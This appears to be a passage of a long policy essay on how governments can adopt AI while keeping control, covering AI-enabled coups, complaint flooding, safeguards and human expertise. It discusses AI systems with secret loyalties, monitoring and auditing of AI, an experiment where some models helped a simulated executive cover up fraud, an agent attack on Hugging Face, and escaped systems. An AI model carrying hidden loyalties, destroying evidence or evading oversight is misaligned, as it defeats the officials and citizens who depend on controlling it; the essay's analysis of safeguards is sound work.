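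In the extreme case, a few people could use AI to seize the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this need. A head of state might make military and government AI systems loyal to him personally. A small group might get sole access to the most powerful systems. Or someone who helped build the systems might give them a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the government until they were told to act against it.

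### A leader who can't check

A secret loyalty in AI systems would make a leader's own power useless. A president could have an army of AI agents that seemed perfectly obedient and not know that it obeyed someone else. Even without a plot, ordinary mistakes could make the systems do something other than what the president wants.

Rozenshtein suggests that the president could keep a proxy accurate by personally reviewing a few of its decisions from time to time. Suppose it makes a million decisions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. If the president reviews 20 at random, the chance of seeing even one mistake is

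1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

A 95% chance would require reviewing 299 decisions. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 100 hours, which a president couldn't spare but three officials could manage in a week. In this respect, an AI system would be much easier to supervise than three million people, provided the president kept some officials who knew the work and felt free to report bad news. Random checks would do little to detect a secret loyalty, though, because it might affect only one decision, such as an order to troops during a disputed election.

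Speed causes a different problem. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, an American military AI system detects a foreign probe of the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and launches a counterattack under authority that people gave it in advance. Three minutes later it has disabled air defences abroad. The president learns of this at breakfast. Her government has become more powerful, but she has less control than Truman had, even though Rozenshtein lists such systems among the ways AI would concentrate power in the White House.

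Swapping one AI system for another may also be harder than Schneier and Sanders suggest. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that automation is making the bureaucracy harder to remove. Both views could be right, because a new president could change a system's instructions in minutes but need years to replace the system if an agency has arranged its records and procedures around one supplier's product.

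Other people could check the systems when the president can't or won't. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive branch need Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Rozenshtein likes the general idea but notes that a president could veto such a law or interpret it narrowly.

### The cost of refusing

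A government that avoids AI can still lose control, because the companies it regulates will use AI anyway. For example, a tax office's inspectors might need a week to trace one company's payments through its subsidiaries. If the company's software can rearrange those subsidiaries every night, the inspectors will always be studying a structure that no longer exists. The tax office will have delegated nothing to AI and kept all its legal powers, but it won't be able to collect the tax.

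Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argued that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that the gap would probably widen because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. An agency without its own experts would struggle to judge a supplier's claims or to follow what AI companies were doing. Power could also shift within the government towards whichever bodies adopted AI first. The Defense Department already accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts.

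Waiting could also make adoption more dangerous. If agencies hold back for years and then face a crisis, they may rush to install AI without testing it. By then the systems will probably be more capable, which makes them riskier to use without good checks, and there may be fewer suppliers to bargain with. An agency that starts earlier can make its mistakes on small projects and train its staff as it goes.

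Forethought accepts that early use of AI has its own risks. Officials could come to want more automation than they can manage, and could become reluctant to regulate companies they rely on. One reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* objected that it gave too little attention to such risks, including that governments would become dependent on AI. That is a serious objection to adopting AI everywhere, but a weaker one to giving tax inspectors a tool that traces payments, because they can check its findings against bank records.

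Federal adoption has sped up since then. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the government's April 2026 inventory, according to the Washington Examiner. The same month, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that AI use was still concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Small agencies may therefore be the most likely to adopt it in a rush.

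### Two hundred pages in a few minutes

Citizens have adopted AI faster than many of the agencies they write to. Lawyers who work for British local councils say most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and the longest they know of runs to about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting. An official reading two minutes a page would need nearly seven hours to finish that complaint, which AI could have written in minutes. Some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to check those letters for a real grievance. A senior caseworker for one member of parliament said about half the office's emails now involve AI to some degree.

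Requests have sometimes grown more in length than in number. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases of such surges in 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blamed AI-written claims. If a court could only just keep up with 1,000 new cases a month, a 55% rise would put it 6,600 cases behind after a year, which is more than six months of work. In the United States, people without lawyers now bring a larger share of federal court cases, and their cases have become longer.

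It is hard to know how much of this AI has caused. Schmitz and colleagues plotted numbers for 12 services, and only some began to surge around ChatGPT's release in 2022. Most of AI's effect so far seems to come from chatbots that make text easier to write. AI agents that find a benefit, fill in the form and appeal against a refusal could add much more, especially for services that offer money but have complicated rules.

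Many of these letters help the people who send them. A disabled man who can't afford a lawyer can now challenge a refusal in proper legal terms. Appeals could also help governments control their own software, because officials can't easily correct mistakes they rarely hear about. If a tool had explained income averaging to everyone who received a Robodebt letter and drafted their appeals, the scheme might have collapsed much sooner. But appeals help only if the agency can read them.

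Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most of these surges. The quickest methods are obstacles such as fees, and Australia has considered charging for freedom of information requests again. A £30 fee would not deter a developer contesting a planning decision, but it might stop a care worker from contesting a parking fine. Some British bodies have set word limits, and Wiltshire Council is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft replies, 凤凰网 reported. That would save a lot of time, but software would then be writing the complaint, reading it and suggesting the answer, and officials might not notice if it got the point wrong at every step.

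### Does slow change keep people in charge?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform institutions quickly enough for people to lose control of them. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories got little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

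They expect high-stakes uses to spread slowest, because mistakes are harmful and hard to foresee. For example, a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

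Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for human control on the difference between capability and power. A very capable system may have no permission to do anything, so people can stay in charge by limiting what it may do, even if they can't be sure of its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every output, because they expect that person either to approve outputs without checking them or to lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, alarms, automatic cut-offs, minimal access to data, and reversible actions. They predict that controlling AI will be a growing part of many people's jobs.

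This is a sensible answer to the evidence that people make poor reviewers, but it is less convincing where it relies on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to control AI well mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Their example is Cruise, a driverless car company that took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But a benefits agency has no rivals, so claimants couldn't go elsewhere during the years when Robodebt was sending them false debts.

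They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments in which chatbots changed political opinions more than campaign advertising did are a poor test of the persuasion prediction, because changing one's mind about tuition fees in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. A better test would be whether a chatbot could persuade a minister to approve a bad contract.

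Events in 2026 have supported the prediction that civilian government would adopt AI slowly. The UAE's first government AI agents, for instance, mostly assist staff. But slow adoption protects human control only if government staff stay. The General Services Administration's deep staff cuts could leave it short of expertise well before it has much capable software.

The essay excludes military AI, which is where governments have moved fastest. Slow adoption also doesn't protect a government from systems that other people run. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July didn't depend on any ministry adopting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded part of this point when they wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational change. They recommend better defences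 for places such as hospitals and power grids instead of strict limits on AI companies. They also admit that the US government is not very good at the ordinary policymaking this would take, which is awkward for a theory that relies on ordinary institutions.

Their position has moved somewhat closer to that of people who fear a rapid loss of control. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written with the *AI 2027* scenario team, Kapoor et al. (2025) agreed that nobody should let AI control critical systems by itself. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are a source of stability but need serious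 reform.

Much therefore depends on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI is improving fast at tasks whose answers are easy to check, but that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by the best AI agents. Those results date from about July, so newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly. Even if AI research sped up enormously, a pensions office would still need time to change how it works. But it would have to choose and check systems that changed much faster than its staff could learn about them.

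### More control or less from the same tool

Suppose a council buys software to summarise complaints and draft replies. In one month, it groups 300 letters about missed bin collections and shows that they all come from one route. No clerk had noticed the pattern, because the letters had gone to different desks. The council fixes the route and now has more control over its own service.

To keep that control, the council needs its staff to spend some of the hours they save reading whole letters, chosen at random, to find out what the summaries leave out. Staff must also be able to change what the software looks for and check that the next summaries reflect the change. Somebody must have the authority to overrule a reply, and the council must be able to answer urgent letters if the software fails.

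If the council instead cuts staff hours by the amount the software saves, the same software will reduce its control. Residents may write to complain that the automatic replies are wrong, but officials will see those complaints only in the software's summaries. A council that refused the software could also lose some control if its staff fell months behind with the letters.

A president with an obedient AI bureaucracy needs the same things as the council, plus officials who can safely say that an order has gone wrong. The president may be tempted to remove those officials, because they are also the most able to resist.

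## How can a government use AI and keep the power to take work back?

A government can use AI and still take work back, but it needs to pay in advance for searchable records, staff who decide some cases themselves, contracts it can leave, and practice at working without the software. No single safeguard protects all four parts of effective control, and the evidence for safeguards is uneven. American benefits agencies have re-checked random cases for decades, but most safeguards designed for AI are still proposals.

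| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Records of evidence used and left out | Finding out what the system did | Proposed, not tested |
| Forced pauses and written counter-arguments | Overruling it in a case | Proposed, not tested |
| Random re-decision by people | Finding out what it did; keeping skilled staff | Long use in US benefits programmes |
| A second model | Finding out what it did | Experiments with mixed results |
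| Agents that refuse illegal orders | Keeping its aims within the law | Early tests; results vary by model |
| Narrow permissions | Overruling it before much harm is done | Common practice in computer security |
| Expiry dates and exit rights | Stopping or replacing it | Experience with laws and cloud contracts |
| Drills without the software | Stopping it while the work continues | Experience in aviation, power grids and hospitals |

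### Recording what the system left out

The environment minister who never learned of the flood scheme involving farmers could not see what her briefing omitted. Niu proposes that AI systems record such omissions. With each important output, the system would list the documents that reached the model, those it found but ranked too low to use, and the passages it cut for lack of space. Each exclusion would carry a standard code, such as "duplicate" or "too old". In a welfare case, the list would show which records about the claimant the software used, gave less weight or dropped.

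An auditor could count the codes over a year instead of reading every list. The auditor might find that the software dropped landlords' letters as too long in 30% of refused housing claims but only 5% of approved ones. Officials could then raise the length limit. The auditor would not need to see inside the supplier's model, which makes the audit easier to write into a contract.

The agency would have to store a lot of sensitive data, and the lists would still have gaps. A study that was never in the archive couldn't appear on them, and the farming study would appear only if the system also kept a long list of documents it nearly selected. The lists also wouldn't show how the model used the documents it did receive.

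Niu's second measure is to slow down approval. Before accepting a high-stakes draft, an official would have to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason. This protects the power to overrule the AI, but an extra five minutes on each of a million decisions would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for 52 full-time staff. Busy officials may also paste in the same reason every time. Niu expects companies to avoid such delays and so wants purchasing rules or regulation to require them.

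Niu would also stop the people who improve a system's scores from deciding whether it is safe to release. One American health algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. It gave too little priority to sick Black patients, and the problem stayed largely hidden until outside researchers audited it. A separate safety team could ask whether cost was the right target. Niu suggests checking whether such a team has ever delayed or blocked a release. The UAE, by contrast, has let the teams that introduce AI agents also choose the indicators for judging them.

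Niu's last measure is to attach a counter-argument to each draft and have the official record which side they accepted and why. That would make disagreement routine, so nobody would need unusual courage to object. But it will help little if the same model writes both sides from the same documents.

### Deciding some cases again

Having people decide some of a system's cases again is the most direct way to learn how often it is wrong. American unemployment insurance has long had a programme that does this. Trained investigators take random samples of paid and denied claims, verify the facts and reconstruct each claim, according to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. When they find an error, they record its cause and who was responsible. States must take part, and the federal government uses the results to find "system-wide problems",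 as NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) explains.

The programme is useful, but it re-checks only 480 paid claims a year in most states and 360 in the ten smallest, according to the Department of Labor. It covered Michigan throughout the MiDAS affair. A random check does little good if it is too small, if it covers the wrong kind of decision, or if its results go to people who don't act on them.

A reviewer checking an AI's work should record her own answer before seeing the AI's. Otherwise she may follow the AI's answer, as people often do when their job is to approve a machine's output.

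#### One per cent of a million cases

Suppose a benefits agency's software decides a million cases a year, and staff redo a random 1% of them (10,000) from scratch.

American experience gives a rough idea of the staff needed. The Food and Nutrition Service (2026), which oversees food stamps, estimates that states spend 391,007 hours a year re-checking 46,418 cases, or about 8.4 hours each, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the agency's notice. PolicyRisk's *USDA Updates SNAP Negative Case Review Form Schedule* gives only about 3.15 hours for re-checking a case in which the state refused or ended food stamps. An older notice, *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement*, gives an average of 10.09 hours for unemployment claims.

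If each person works 1,600 hours a year, the agency would need about 20 reviewers at the fastest of these rates, 53 at the food stamps rate and 63 at the slowest. If each reviewer costs £50,000, a team of 53 would add £2.65 to the cost of each of the million decisions, about as much as making officials pause for five minutes on every case.

The sample would measure the overall error rate well. If the software gets 2% of cases wrong, reviewers should find about 200 errors. The 95% margin of error is

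1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.27 percentage points.

The agency could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 1.7% and 2.3%. If the supplier updated the model and the rate rose to 3%, the next year's sample would almost certainly show the increase. With only 480 cases, the margin of error would be about 1.25 points, and the agency could easily miss the change. Precision depends on the number of cases re-decided, not their share of the total, so a country with ten million cases would also need to re-decide only about 10,000.

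The reviewers will make mistakes too. Suppose they get 5% of cases wrong, independently of the software, and every decision is a simple yes or no. They would disagree with the software in about 680 cases, and the reviewer would be wrong in 490 of them. Senior staff would need to settle all 680 before the agency published an error rate, and they would still miss about ten cases in which the software and the reviewer had made the same mistake.

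Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects n people, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance is about 10% for a fault affecting ten people, 63% for one affecting a hundred, and 95% for one affecting about 300. A single wrong case among 200 errors may not look like part of a pattern.

Suppose the software wrongly refuses 300 of the 2,000 foster carers who apply. The sample would include about 20 foster carers, three of them wrongly refused. If the agency also re-decided 200 foster carers' cases, it would expect to find 30 wrong refusals, and the extra work would take roughly one more reviewer. American unemployment insurance already draws separate samples for three kinds of denial, according to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*. But the agency would still depend on appeals and complaints to find wrong refusals in groups that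 nobody had thought to sample separately.

Reviewers who re-decide a sample of cases would see only about 200 of the 20,000 wrong decisions, so the benefit comes from tracing the causes of those errors and reopening similar cases. The agency should draw the sample after the software has decided, so that the software can't handle those cases more carefully than the rest.

### Asking a second model

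A second AI model is much cheaper than 53 reviewers, and the agency could run it on every case. As with AI advisers, the benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If both are wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, the second model will repeat only 400 of the first one's 20,000 mistakes. If it repeats half of them, 10,000 wrong decisions will go through with both models in agreement, and officials may trust those decisions more than they should.

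Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match.

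Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on questions closer to government work. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Weak models probably lowered the vote's accuracy, since the worst scored only 57.7%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an official who didn't know the answer couldn't have told which model to believe.

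A second model can still help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them. When another company's model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. This combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

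*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently. It recommends measuring again after every update how often the models fail together. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that a second model needs an outside standard to check against. A benefits agency, for example, would need to give the second model the law and the claimant's original records, not the first model's summary of them.

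The agency could send cases to a person when the models disagree, and decide a random sample of cases again to find errors when the models agree. It would have to pay for a second contract and for staff to settle the disagreements, but it would also have a working alternative if it wanted to replace its main supplier.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Records and re-checks reveal problems after a decision. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing some of them by requiring governments' AI agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. An AI agent built only to obey would lack a human official's reasons to refuse. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) explains that lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent against governments, partly because officials often have legal immunity and the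 public pays the damages.

This safeguard helps parliament keep an agent's aims within the law, but it limits a minister's power to overrule the agent in a particular case. That limit is meant to stop her from, for example, ordering audits of her opponents.

Some models already refuse obvious crimes. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated chief executive told AI agents to help cover up fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 complied in all ten runs, Grok-4 complied in half of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused. A government therefore can't assume that a model it buys will refuse. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to everyday administration. It gives agents harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, depending, for example, on how they handle personal data.

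The main difficulty is settling what the law requires. An agent could use its own judgement, but it might reach very unusual conclusions and act on them across the whole government. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict what a court would decide. They also see problems with this, since many rules that bind governments never reach a court.

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show why it matters whose interpretation of the law an AI agent follows. An agent that correctly predicted the rulings of the highest Dutch administrative court would have kept reclaiming whole years of benefit until 2019. In Australia, an agent that followed the government lawyers' 2014 advice would have refused to average people's incomes. But if the department could have told the agent that averaging was lawful, it could have overridden that refusal with one instruction.

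Giving the executive the final word would therefore remove much of the protection. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to disobey those interpretations. Giving the courts the final word could give a few judges too much power, because one judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first.

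Agents also need to know the law. In Manrique and colleagues' tests, only 53% of the models' numbered legal citations were correct, though the best model reached 90%. The models couldn't look anything up, so an agent with access to a legal database should do better. Agents would be much slower if human lawyers had to check every doubtful point. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a strict requirement could hold back useful government AI.

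Agents could also follow the law too strictly. Participants in the workshop Lawfare reported on worried that automatic compliance would enforce rules more aggressively than lawmakers ever intended. An AI agent handling housing cases that enforced every deadline to the minute would evict tenants when an official would have given them another day.

For these reasons, the proposal would work best against clear and serious abuses, such as destroying evidence or cutting off payments to districts that voted for the opposition. It would do less to prevent a doubtful reading of a benefits rule on which lawyers disagree.

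### Permissions, expiry dates and exits

An agency can limit the damage from a bad decision by giving software only the access it needs. Suppose software may cut a household's benefit by up to £20 without an official's approval, for up to 5,000 households a day. It could then wrongly take at most £100,000 a day, which leaves officials time to notice and reverse the cuts. But software can still make mistakes within its limits, and several AI agents may together be able to do what none could alone. Managers will also want to relax limits that slow the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value is lost to a restriction, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

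A government could also make each delegation expire, say after two years, unless a minister or parliament renews it. The British Parliament must regularly renew the legal basis of the armed forces, a practice that goes back to 1689. This brings the subject back before Parliament, but nobody expects it to refuse, because the country would then have no lawful way to keep an army. An expiry date for AI would become a similar formality if the agency couldn't work without the software. Renewal would be more useful if it depended on the latest error rate and on proof that staff could still take over.

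An agency can replace a supplier more easily if its contract lets it take its records and decision logs in a usable form, keep the instructions and test cases its staff wrote, and go on using the old system during the handover. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers of cloud services to switch supplier and take their data with them. But the law can't transfer staff habits or years of adjustments to one company's model. An agency could test how quickly it can switch by handing a few thousand cases to another supplier each year and timing the move. The test would cost money, and the main supplier may charge more for a contract that is easy to leave.

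### Practising without the software

Cyberattacks in other fields have shown how much depends on people who can work by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by going to substations and switching the power back on by hand. When ransomware forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers in May 2021, hospitals kept treating patients with pen and paper, but they had to cancel many appointments. Full recovery took about four months.

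In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots mostly flew well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Benefits staff may have the same problem, because how to fill in a form is easier to remember than how to judge whether an unusual claimant qualifies.

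A benefits agency could switch off the software in one region for a week and have staff decide every case there. It would learn how long decisions took, how many were wrong, and whether staff could find the records they needed. Families there might wait longer for their money, so the agency would have to warn them and pay urgent claims first. Managers could make the drill useless by choosing a quiet week and bringing in their best people.

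The team that re-decides cases could act as a small reserve. The agency handles about 19,200 cases a week. If an ordinary decision takes an hour by hand, 53 people could decide about 1,600 a week, or 8% of the total. The agency could cover part of the gap by continuing to pay existing claimants last month's amount while staff dealt with new and urgent claims. Some payments would be wrong, but the agency could correct them later, and far fewer families would go without money. A border force or an air defence unit couldn't rely on last month's decisions, so it would need many more trained people.

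### Measuring human influence

These safeguards apply to one system or agency at a time. Kulveit and colleagues also want governments to measure human influence across society. For the economy, they suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money these systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely read or watched material still comes from people. For politics, they would track the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and the security services. They also want early warnings of changes in one area that weaken human influence in another, such as companies using AI to lobby for weaker limits on AI.

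The measures could reveal a slow change that no single agency would notice, but they are hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no outside standard to compare them with, and that researchers still need to learn when AI helps people and when it displaces their influence. A ministry that uses AI to draft most of its policy papers may have lost influence, or its officials may have more time to debate the papers.

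A single agency could instead track its own results on the four-part test, including how often officials overrule the software. It would have to be careful about turning these measures into targets, because if ministers rewarded agencies for overruling their software, officials could easily raise the number by changing decisions that didn't matter.

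## What government expertise would still matter, and when would it have to be in place?

The expertise most likely to keep its value helps a government find out what an AI system did, decide whether that was acceptable and make corrections last. It includes testing AI systems, knowing how an agency works in practice, and writing laws and contracts. Routine drafting, summarising and casework are losing value first. Much of the useful work has to happen before an agency hands decisions over to AI. If the shortest forecasts of AI progress are right, someone who joins a government in 2027 may have only a year or two to do that work.

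| Expertise | When software decides | When AI advises | When a system evades control | Where the skill loses value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and investigating AI | Measures errors after each update | Checks whether advice changes with the wording | Works out which system acted | Developers withhold access |
| Knowing how an agency works | Spots decisions that make no sense in practice | Notices missing options | Keeps the service running by hand | The agency reorganises around the software |
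| Administrative and constitutional law | Sets which decisions need a person, and how to appeal | Settles who answers for a drafted text | Finds a legal power to disconnect it | Nobody can carry out the court's order |
| Audit | Traces payments to evidence | Compares briefings with their sources | Reconstructs what the system changed | The system writes all the records |
| Procurement | Buys access to logs and a way out | Buys a separate source of advice | Obliges suppliers to help | Only one supplier can do the work |
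| Crisis command | Decides who gets served first in a shutdown | Acts before the reports agree | Coordinates companies, police and armed forces | Events move faster than people can |
| Intelligence | Looks for foreign tampering | Compares AI reports with human sources | Tells an escaped system from a hostile state | Every source passes through the same software |
| Diplomacy | Agrees limits on delegation | Finds out what foreign leaders will accept | Gets copies removed abroad | Foreign leaders can't control their own systems |
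| Political judgement | Chooses aims and tolerable errors | Rejects advice the public won't accept | Decides what to give up to stop it | Ministers can no longer change anything |

### Testing AI systems

In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on AI's growing risks. It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham questioned the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement to keep people in control, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

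Without the institute, Burnham would have had little to compare with the companies' own accounts of their models. But so far he has only asked the companies to be open, so it isn't clear how much difference the testers' warning will make.

Testers also need access and the right to report what they find. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had redacted material. A government tester under similar terms might know that a model was dangerous but be unable to show parliament why.

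AI may eventually do much of this testing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models come close to METR's standard, while the models of a year ago were clearly below it. Human testers may therefore spend less time inventing tests and more time deciding which results would justify stopping a system.

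### Knowing the agency and the law

Suppose that every November a benefits agency's software flags 3,000 farm workers for hiding income. A tester might confirm that the wage records and the claims don't match. An official who has worked with farm employers would know that many of them file their summer wage records late, so the workers have hidden nothing. She would also know whom to call to get the flags removed.

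If AI only advises, experience helps an official notice when a plan relies on local offices the agency has closed. That experience loses value quickly once nobody in the agency does the work any more. Some of these officials may move into new jobs. Will reported that the Library of Congress now has an "AI ops" role for staff who do the operational work behind colleagues' AI projects.

Government lawyers decide what an agency may delegate. English courts have accepted since the *Carltona* case of 1943 that officials can take decisions in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for those decisions. It is unclear how far that reasoning extends to software. A lawyer could settle the question for one agency by drafting a law that lists the decisions the software may take, requires reasons for each and gives claimants a quick appeal.

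AI could draft such a law in minutes. Lawyers' knowledge of which limits a court would enforce, and who could bring a case, would stay useful for longer. But even that knowledge would help little if a court ordered an agency to restore a family's benefit and no one there could get the software to do it.

### Audit and procurement

An auditor is most useful when she has evidence that the software didn't produce. Suppose a system reports that contractors have repaired 400 school roofs, but 40 of the repairs never happened. If she visits 20 of the schools at random, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one unrepaired roof. Even a misaligned system that could alter every invoice would have trouble changing what she sees there. Many government decisions leave no physical trace, though. An auditor of tax assessments, for example, would have to rely on bank records or interviews.

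Buying AI is hard partly because the product keeps changing. Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, thinks AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment", since many tools have improved dramatically within a year. On this view, an agency should avoid committing to one product. The National Nuclear Security Administration, by contrast, uses only specific models so that it can trust their output, according to Will.

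A good buyer would try to combine the two approaches. The contract could let the agency change supplier at short notice but forbid the supplier from changing the model without warning. These terms require someone who understands both contracts and testing, and they are hard to negotiate if only one company can do the work.

### Crises, foreign governments and politics

A cyberattack hit Britain's work and pensions ministry in November 2026. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and he ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences. In such a crisis, AI could list the damaged systems and estimate how long each repair would take, but a commander would still have to tell the ministry which payments to make first and get banks and police to cooperate.

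People can do little of this during an attack that lasts only seconds or minutes, so commanders would have to set the rules beforehand, for example by deciding which services software may disconnect without human approval. Their experience would still matter, but they would use it more in exercises and planning than during the attack.

An intelligence officer might learn from a foreign engineer that a company had lost track of one of its models. Even thorough analysis of the attack might not reveal that. Her advantage shrinks if the engineer's messages, the translation and the agency's summary all pass through the same compromised software.

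Diplomats would then have to persuade the foreign government to act. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. One of his aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. A diplomat negotiating this needs to know what testers can verify, or the agreement will contain promises nobody can check. AI could help her prepare, but it can't give her the authority to commit her country. A foreign president who no longer controls his own AI systems may be unable to keep even a sincere promise.

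Political judgement matters most where there is no correct answer. Suppose an AI adviser tells a minister that stricter checks would prevent £50 million of fraud but delay payments to 4,000 honest families. Better forecasting could make both numbers more accurate, but it would not settle whether preventing the fraud justifies the delays. Voters can hold the minister accountable for that choice at an election, as long as she has the practical power to make a different one.

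### The skills most at risk

Tasks tend to be more exposed to AI when their results are easy to check. Newsroom America reported that AI has advanced fastest in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and is weaker at work that needs judgement. In government, adding up pension contributions is more exposed than deciding whether a man with a bad back can work. Routine letters, meeting notes and summaries are also exposed, because most mistakes in them are easy to fix.

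The effect so far looks modest. According to Will, an official at the US State Department estimated that its chatbot saves people an average of about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The department now also teaches new diplomats which AI tools to use and how not to use them.

Agencies may still want trainees to do some of this work, because people learn to judge briefings by writing them and having their mistakes corrected.

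### What if AI is better at all of it?

A serious objection to the whole list of expertise is that if AI becomes better than people at every skill in the table, adding people would only cause mistakes and delay. Human testers would miss faults that AI would find, and human lawyers would misread cases that AI would get right. If officials took two days to approve emergency payments that the software got right, thousands of families would get their money two days late.

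In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more government work, so there will be more work where combining them tends to hurt.

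One reply is that someone has to choose when AI systems disagree. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch and he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

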